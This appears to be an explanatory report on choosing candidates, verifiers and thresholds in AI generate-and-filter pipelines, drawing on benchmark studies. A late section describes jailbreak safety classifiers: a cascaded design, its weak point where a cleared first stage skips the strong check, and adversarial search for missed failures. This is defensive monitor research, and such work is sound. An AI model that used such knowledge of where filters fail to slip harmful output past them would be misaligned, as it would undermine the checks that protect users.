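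These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because checking a major result can take mathematicians months or years. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

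### What a report should state

Emadi proposes reporting every score with a "resource envelope", a record of the task, the resources used to develop and run the system, the information available to it, and the procedure. The table lists the most important entries for a generate-and-filter pipeline, filled in for GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Video-Holmes.

| What to state | Video-Holmes result |
|---|---|
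| Candidates drawn | Eight per question, all from Qwen3.5-27B |
| Attempts discarded | 1.06% of candidates, which had no readable answer, and three questions where the verifier couldn't load the video |
| Compute | One verifier run per question, with 32 video frames; no token counts |
| Selector | GPT-5.6 Sol, which could also give an answer from outside the pool |
| Accuracy without selection | 55.6% for one candidate, 58.9% for a vote and 54.1% for the verifier alone |
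| Evaluator not used for selection | The answer key, which the verifier never saw |

The discarded attempts should include whole problems the system failed to solve and runs that crashed. Adamczewski and Bloom, for example, say they left out extra attempts that infrastructure failures had cut short.

A separate evaluator matters most when correct candidates are rare. In the earlier example, where 1% of candidates were correct, drawing 100 candidates gave a success rate of only 8.3%. If the verifier that selected the submissions had also scored them, the reported success rate would have been close to 100%, because almost every submission would already have passed that verifier.

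On Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate with Qwen's candidates than when it answered once alone, but it might have done even better by answering several times and taking a vote. The token counts are missing, so a team can't tell what each option costs or which would be the better use of its money.

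## How should candidates, checks and thresholds be chosen?

A team should choose the parts of its pipeline by testing them together on its own tasks, because the best choice depends on the generator, the verifier, the budget and the harm a wrong answer does. Each decision affects the next, so it helps to take them in this order:

1. Label a small pilot. Draw several candidates for each of a sample of typical tasks, and find out which are correct.
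2. Run the verifier on the same candidates and measure p, τ and f.
3. Use these measurements to divide the budget between generators, candidates and checks.
4. Set the threshold to suit the number of candidates.
5. Decide when to submit nothing.

### The pilot

Iyengar usually used 32 labelled candidates per task. The MATH experiments used 64 problems, so each generator needed 2,048 labels. A program can label maths answers almost for free, but a pilot of this size would be expensive if experts had to read every candidate.

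The pilot has to use the generator that the team will deploy, because a verifier's error rates depend on which generator's mistakes it checks. Iyengar also tried to forecast the coverage of 175 software systems from the 16 oldest. Every method's forecast was far too low, because the later systems were much stronger.

A team should keep some labelled tasks out of the planning and use them to test the set-up it chooses. If it compares dozens of set-ups on the same tasks, it will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck, so it needs fresh tasks to measure how good that set-up is.

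### Dividing the budget

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses the pilot's measurements to predict the success rate of every set-up the budget allows, then picks the one with the highest predicted rate. The set-ups differ in which models generate candidates, how many candidates each model generates, how many times a judge checks each candidate and how high the threshold is.

Iyengar tested the planner on public data from seven benchmarks in maths, science, programming and software repair. The planner used pilot data from half of the tasks to choose a set-up for the other half. Its regret is the gap, in percentage points, between that set-up's performance and that of the best one in hindsight.

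The planner's regret was between 0.02 and 0.8 points. Every fixed rule Iyengar compared it with lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, as the table shows.

| Fixed rule | A setting where it did badly | Regret of the rule | Regret of the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the strongest model | MATH | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Give every model an equal share | MATH | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | MATH | 19.8 | 0.5 |
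| Ask a judge once about each candidate | GPQA | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| Ask judges nine times about each candidate | GPQA | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Accept patches that score above 0.5 | Software repair | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Submit a random patch without checking | Software repair | 3.6 | 0.3 |

The planner's largest gains over the strongest-model rule are less impressive than they look. On MATH, one answer from the strongest model, Llama-3-70B, cost about eight times as much as one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The smallest budget didn't cover a single answer from the larger model, so the rule scored zero, while the planner drew three answers from the smaller model and reached 36%. No sensible team would follow the rule with so small a budget, and with large budgets it was nearly optimal. The MATH experiments also used a simulated verifier. The results for GPQA and software repair, which used real verifiers, are a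 better guide to how much planning can help.

The planner's own figures also make it look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the version that suited each setting. On software repair, the best version let p, τ and f vary together from issue to issue. A simpler version, which used one τ for every issue, had a regret of 2.4 points, almost as bad as the fixed threshold. A third version, which chose automatically between these two, had a regret of 0.6 points.

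There are settings where a simple rule does as well or better:

- On CodeContests with real tests, the strongest-model rule had a regret of 0.9 points and the planner 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance.
- If every model charges the same price per token, or the price rises only with the square root of the model's size, the strongest-model rule was the best possible choice on CodeContests. The planner lost about half a point to it.
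- On MATH-500, asking a judge once had a regret of only 0.1 points, so there was almost nothing for a planner to gain.
- For predicting coverage, extending a simple curve from the pilot was slightly more accurate than Iyengar's method, with an average error of 2.6 points against 3.3.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the set-ups correctly. If it predicts success rates of 50% and 45% for two set-ups whose true rates are 40% and 35%, both forecasts are ten points too high, but it still picks the better set-up. On MATH, its worst forecast was off by 11 points on average, mostly because the planning tasks and the test tasks differed in difficulty, which affected every set-up.

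A forecast does more harm when it favours some set-ups over others. When Iyengar had the planner treat the errors of different models and judges as independent, its regret on MATH rose from 0.5 to 1.7 points.

### A threshold for the number of attempts

A strict threshold makes sense only if the pipeline has other candidates to fall back on. In data from the R2E-Gym agent, one repair attempt solved 32.5% of issues. Submitting the patch only if the scoring model rated it above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the threshold rejected 23% of the correct patches. The best of the three thresholds Iyengar tried still lowered the solve rate by 1.8 percentage points.

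With more attempts, a pipeline can reject a correct patch and still have another to submit. The planner therefore used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch did better than using any of these thresholds, so a pipeline that must always give an answer may not need a threshold.

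### When to submit nothing

In all these results, an abstention counts as a failure, just like a wrong answer. If wrong answers do more harm than abstentions, the same threshold can be worth using even with one attempt.

Suppose the threshold of 0.5 also rejected half of the wrong patches (an invented figure). The share of issues with a correct patch would fall from 32.5% to 25.1%, and the share with a wrong patch would fall from 67.5% to about 34%. For every 100 issues, the pipeline would lose about 7 correct patches and avoid about 34 wrong ones. The threshold would be worth using if the harm from a wrong patch were more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

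In general, let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c. If an answer has a chance q of being correct, submitting it is worth q − c(1 − q), which is positive when

q > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline should submit only answers that are more than 50% likely to be correct. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80%, and if it is 99 times the good, the threshold is 99%.

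The next table applies this to the earlier three-grade verifier and shows the chance that a candidate with each grade is correct.

| Grade | When 20% of candidates are correct | When 5% of candidates are correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 93% | 72% |
| Medium | 53% | 19% |
| Low | 3% | under 1% |

With c = 4, the pipeline should submit only high-grade answers on the easier task and nothing on the harder one. The right threshold therefore depends on the difficulty of the task and the penalty for a mistake. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limits on the number of attempts fell for the same reason when they raised the penalty for wrong programs.

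The rule needs scores that work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are correct. Many verifiers' scores don't work this way, but a team can use the pilot to correct them by counting what share of the answers at each score were right. The team should count the answers that the pipeline would have submitted, because the top-scoring answer in a large pool tends to have a score that is too high.

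### Stopping early

A pipeline that picks at random among accepted candidates can stop at the first one without losing anything. Iyengar measured the saving in a simulation based on CodeContests, with budgets counted in answers from an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Budget per problem | Solved using the whole budget | Solved when stopping at the first acceptance | Budget used | Solved when the savings go to open problems |
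|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 95% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 93% | 7.2% |
| 64 | 11.0% | 10.9% | 85% | 11.7% |
| 256 | 15.3% | 15.2% | 75% | 16.0% |

Stopping early saved up to a quarter of the budget with almost the same result. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, because these models never solve most CodeContests problems. A policy that also switched between models after each rejection helped noticeably only at a budget of 16.

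This experiment doesn't count the harm from accepting wrong programs, and a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong on the hard problems that remain. If that harm is large, the team may do better to keep the savings.

Best-of-N can also stop early, but stopping early may miss a later candidate that would have scored higher. A high stopping threshold limits that loss.

### Quick scores against long judgements

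Compute spent on checking leaves less for generating candidates. Montgomery and colleagues tested this trade-off on AIME 2025 by comparing two pipelines with the same total compute for generating and checking. One used their small scoring model as the checker, and the other used Heimdall, the judge that reasons at length. Both pipelines combined the checker's verdicts with a vote, because choosing by highest score alone had been less accurate than voting.

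One of their methods, pessimistic verification, gives each answer its average score minus a penalty for having few votes:

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (votes + 1).

The kennel pool has four scored candidates. The wrong answer, 56, has two votes and an average score of 0.60, which gives a result of 0.37. The correct answer, 147, has one vote and a score of 0.81, so it wins with a result of 0.46. The score-weighted vote chose 56. On AIME 2025, though, the two methods were almost equal with 32 candidates, at 69.1% and 68.8%.

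The scoring model was the better use of compute up to about 2.2 × 10^16 arithmetic operations per problem. That is enough to generate and score about 34 candidates, or to generate eight or nine and have Heimdall check each one twice. At 10^16 operations, the scoring pipeline led by 2.5 percentage points. Above 2.2 × 10^16, extra candidates added little, and Heimdall's more careful checks gave better results.

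On one graphics processor, generating 32 candidates took 24 minutes. The scoring model checked them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 57 minutes to check each of them twice. The crossover came at about 22.5 minutes per problem.

Montgomery and colleagues report that the scoring pipeline had a 15.3-point lead over the Heimdall pipeline at 13.8 minutes. By their timings, that is only long enough to generate one candidate and have Heimdall check it twice, so there were no others to choose from. The scoring pipeline could generate and score 16 candidates in the same time. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could check four candidates, the lead was only 2.8 points.

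These crossover points apply to one pair of verifiers and one competition. The general pattern should hold more widely, because even a perfect check can't select a correct candidate from a pool that doesn't contain one.

### Scoring one by one or comparing together

A verifier given all the candidates at once can detect where they disagree. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) gave a model eight candidates and asked it to reason about them and choose the best. They also trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to do this by rewarding it for choosing a correct candidate. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with candidates from a small and a larger version of the open model Qwen3.

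| Selection method | AIME 2025, 1.7B generator | AIME 2025, 8B generator | LiveCodeBench, 1.7B generator | LiveCodeBench, 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 37.9 | 69.2 | 33.5 | 55.8 |
| Majority vote | 52.6 | 76.7 | – | – |
| 1.7B model, no training in selection | 38.3 | 72.9 | 34.7 | 55.6 |
| 1.7B model, trained on maths selection | 54.2 | 78.3 | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| 8B model, no training in selection | 55.4 | 78.3 | 41.2 | 58.3 |
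| Perfect selector (coverage) | 60.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 67.0 |

Training made the small model about as good at selecting maths answers as a model almost five times its size. Without training, using the small model to select answers was barely better than not selecting at all.

However, the trained selector leads a simple vote on AIME by less than three points, and one problem on this 30-problem test is worth 3.3. The selector also uses more compute, because it has to read eight solutions and reason about them, while counting votes takes almost none. A fair test would let the vote use that extra compute for more candidates. Comparing candidates is easier to justify for programs, where a plain vote isn't possible, but even the 8B selector recovered less than a quarter of what a perfect selector could have gained on the 8B generator's programs.

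Using a large model to select a small model's answers can also be wasteful. The 8B model scored 55.4% on AIME when it chose among the 1.7B model's candidates, but 69.2% when it answered each question itself in a single attempt.

Candidates can be compared quickly. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier built from a single layer, similar to the dozens in a language model. It uses the generator's internal states for all the final answers together to estimate the chance that each is correct. Checking 16 candidates took 0.006 seconds, while a language model that compared them in writing took about 130 seconds.

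The quick verifier was also more accurate, scoring 46.2% against 35.6% on a large set of AIME problems. But the model that compared the candidates in writing had only 1.5 billion parameters and no training in selection. Selectors of that kind did badly in Toshniwal and colleagues' tests, so the result doesn't show that the quick verifier would beat a good judge.

A fairer comparison is with verifiers that score each candidate alone. With 64 candidates on AMC12, another maths competition, the joint verifier was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best of these, a model with 7 billion parameters. The advantage became clear only with about 16 or more candidates, so joint scoring may not be worth using on a small pool. It also needs the generator's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.

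A verifier this fast also lets a pipeline stop generating before any candidate is finished. Kim, Jang and colleagues ran 64 candidates in parallel and asked for a provisional answer whenever one of them wrote the word "Wait". The pipeline stopped all 64 as soon as one provisional answer scored above a threshold. On MATH, this matched the best accuracy of the one-by-one verifiers with less than half the tokens.

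Kim, Jang and colleagues found that adding votes to the 7-billion-parameter verifier's scores lowered accuracy on all five of their problem sets, and that a plain majority vote was the worst method. Montgomery and colleagues found that votes helped, even with the same 1.5-billion-parameter generator. One possible reason is that Kim, Jang and colleagues cut solutions off at 4,096 tokens, while Montgomery and colleagues allowed about 16,000. If the short limit made correct answers rarer, voting would have selected wrong ones more often. A team could find out which method to use by running a pilot with its own length limit.

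### Filtering rare harmful outputs

When a single bad output could do serious harm, it can be worth rejecting many good candidates to prevent it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model added a sentence to a story, and the pipeline had to avoid any sentence in which a character got hurt. A classifier scored each candidate for the risk of injury, and the pipeline drew new candidates until one scored below a threshold.

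The researchers chose the strictest threshold that hardly affected quality, a score of about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences and more than half of everything the generator proposed. People comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences still preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Strict thresholds do little harm in story generation because a story can continue in many good ways. In software repair, a strict threshold may reject the only correct patch. Ziegler and colleagues caution that such thresholds may also do more harm in other kinds of open-ended writing.

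On a test set of about 100,000 passages, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury and rejected a quarter of the harmless ones. About one in 37,000 accepted passages contained an injury, compared with one in 41 before filtering.

Running a strong classifier on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so a designer can first filter them with one that needs less. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (2012) describes this principle in older detection systems. Each early stage catches nearly all the targets but lets through many false alarms, and only the last stage makes the full decision.

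Anthropic uses this design to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first stage of lightweight classifiers screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first stage is a probe on Claude's internal states, and the whole system adds about 1% to compute.

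An invented example shows where the saving in compute comes from. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. The low-compute check flags 99% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. The strong check takes 100 times as much compute and flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The figures in the table hold if the two checks' errors are independent.

| | Strong check on everything | Cheap check, then strong check |
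|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges stopped | 95 | 94 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | About 10,000 | About 500 |
| Compute, with the strong check on everything as 100 | 100 | 6 |

The pipeline blocks an exchange only if both the lightweight first check and the stronger second check flag it, so the first check also prevents most of the second check's false alarms. This benefit shrinks if both checks tend to flag the same harmless exchanges. The main risk is that the first check clears a harmful exchange, because the second check then never runs on it. The first check's threshold therefore has to be set so that it misses few harmful exchanges, even if it flags more harmless ones.

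The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also read each response together with the conversation that led to it, because a response can look harmless out of context. The system refuses 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. Some of those refusals will be correct, so the rate of wrong refusals is below 0.05%.

### What a test without failures can show

A test run with no failures limits how high a filter's failure rate is likely to be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a filter fails on a share r of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n. This chance is about 5% when r = 3/n. For example, a filter that fails on 1% of cases has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 tests without a failure. After n tests without a failure, a team can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

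This means that establishing a very low rate takes a lot of labeling. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, which puts the limit at about one miss in 390. With no misses, the limit would have been about one in 800. To show that the classifier misses fewer than one injury in 10,000, they would have needed 30,000 injuries without a miss. Only 2.4% of their test passages contained an injury, so people would have had to label about 1.2 million passages.

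The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Ziegler and colleagues trained their classifier further on examples that had fooled earlier versions. On the ordinary test set, the first and final versions each missed two injuries. But contractors who were looking for a failure took 26 minutes on average to find one in the final version, compared with 13 minutes in the first. Random tests alone would not have shown this improvement, and they could also miss a weakness that someone might find on purpose.

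### Inspecting the rejects

A team that inspects only accepted candidates can estimate how many of them are wrong, but not how many correct ones the filter rejects. Users won't report those mistakes either, because they don't see the rejected candidates.

In the earlier pipeline, the verifier accepts 260 of 1,000 candidates and rejects 740, of which 20 are correct. A random sample of 100 rejects would contain about three correct candidates on average. If the team found none, as many as 3% of the rejects, or 22 candidates, could still be correct. The filter might then be discarding 11% of all correct candidates, so the team would need a larger sample before calling the loss small.

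Labelled rejects also make it possible to assess a more lenient threshold, because the extra candidates it would let through are currently rejected. Accepted candidates only show what a stricter threshold would remove.

A safety filter's rejects also give early warning of a change in the generator. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and the filter misses 1% of those, so one output in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. If an update to the generator makes harmful outputs ten times as common, they will get through ten times as often, even if the filter is as good as before. A sample of 1,000 accepted outputs would probably contain no harmful ones before or after the update, but the number of harmful outputs among the rejects would rise about tenfold.
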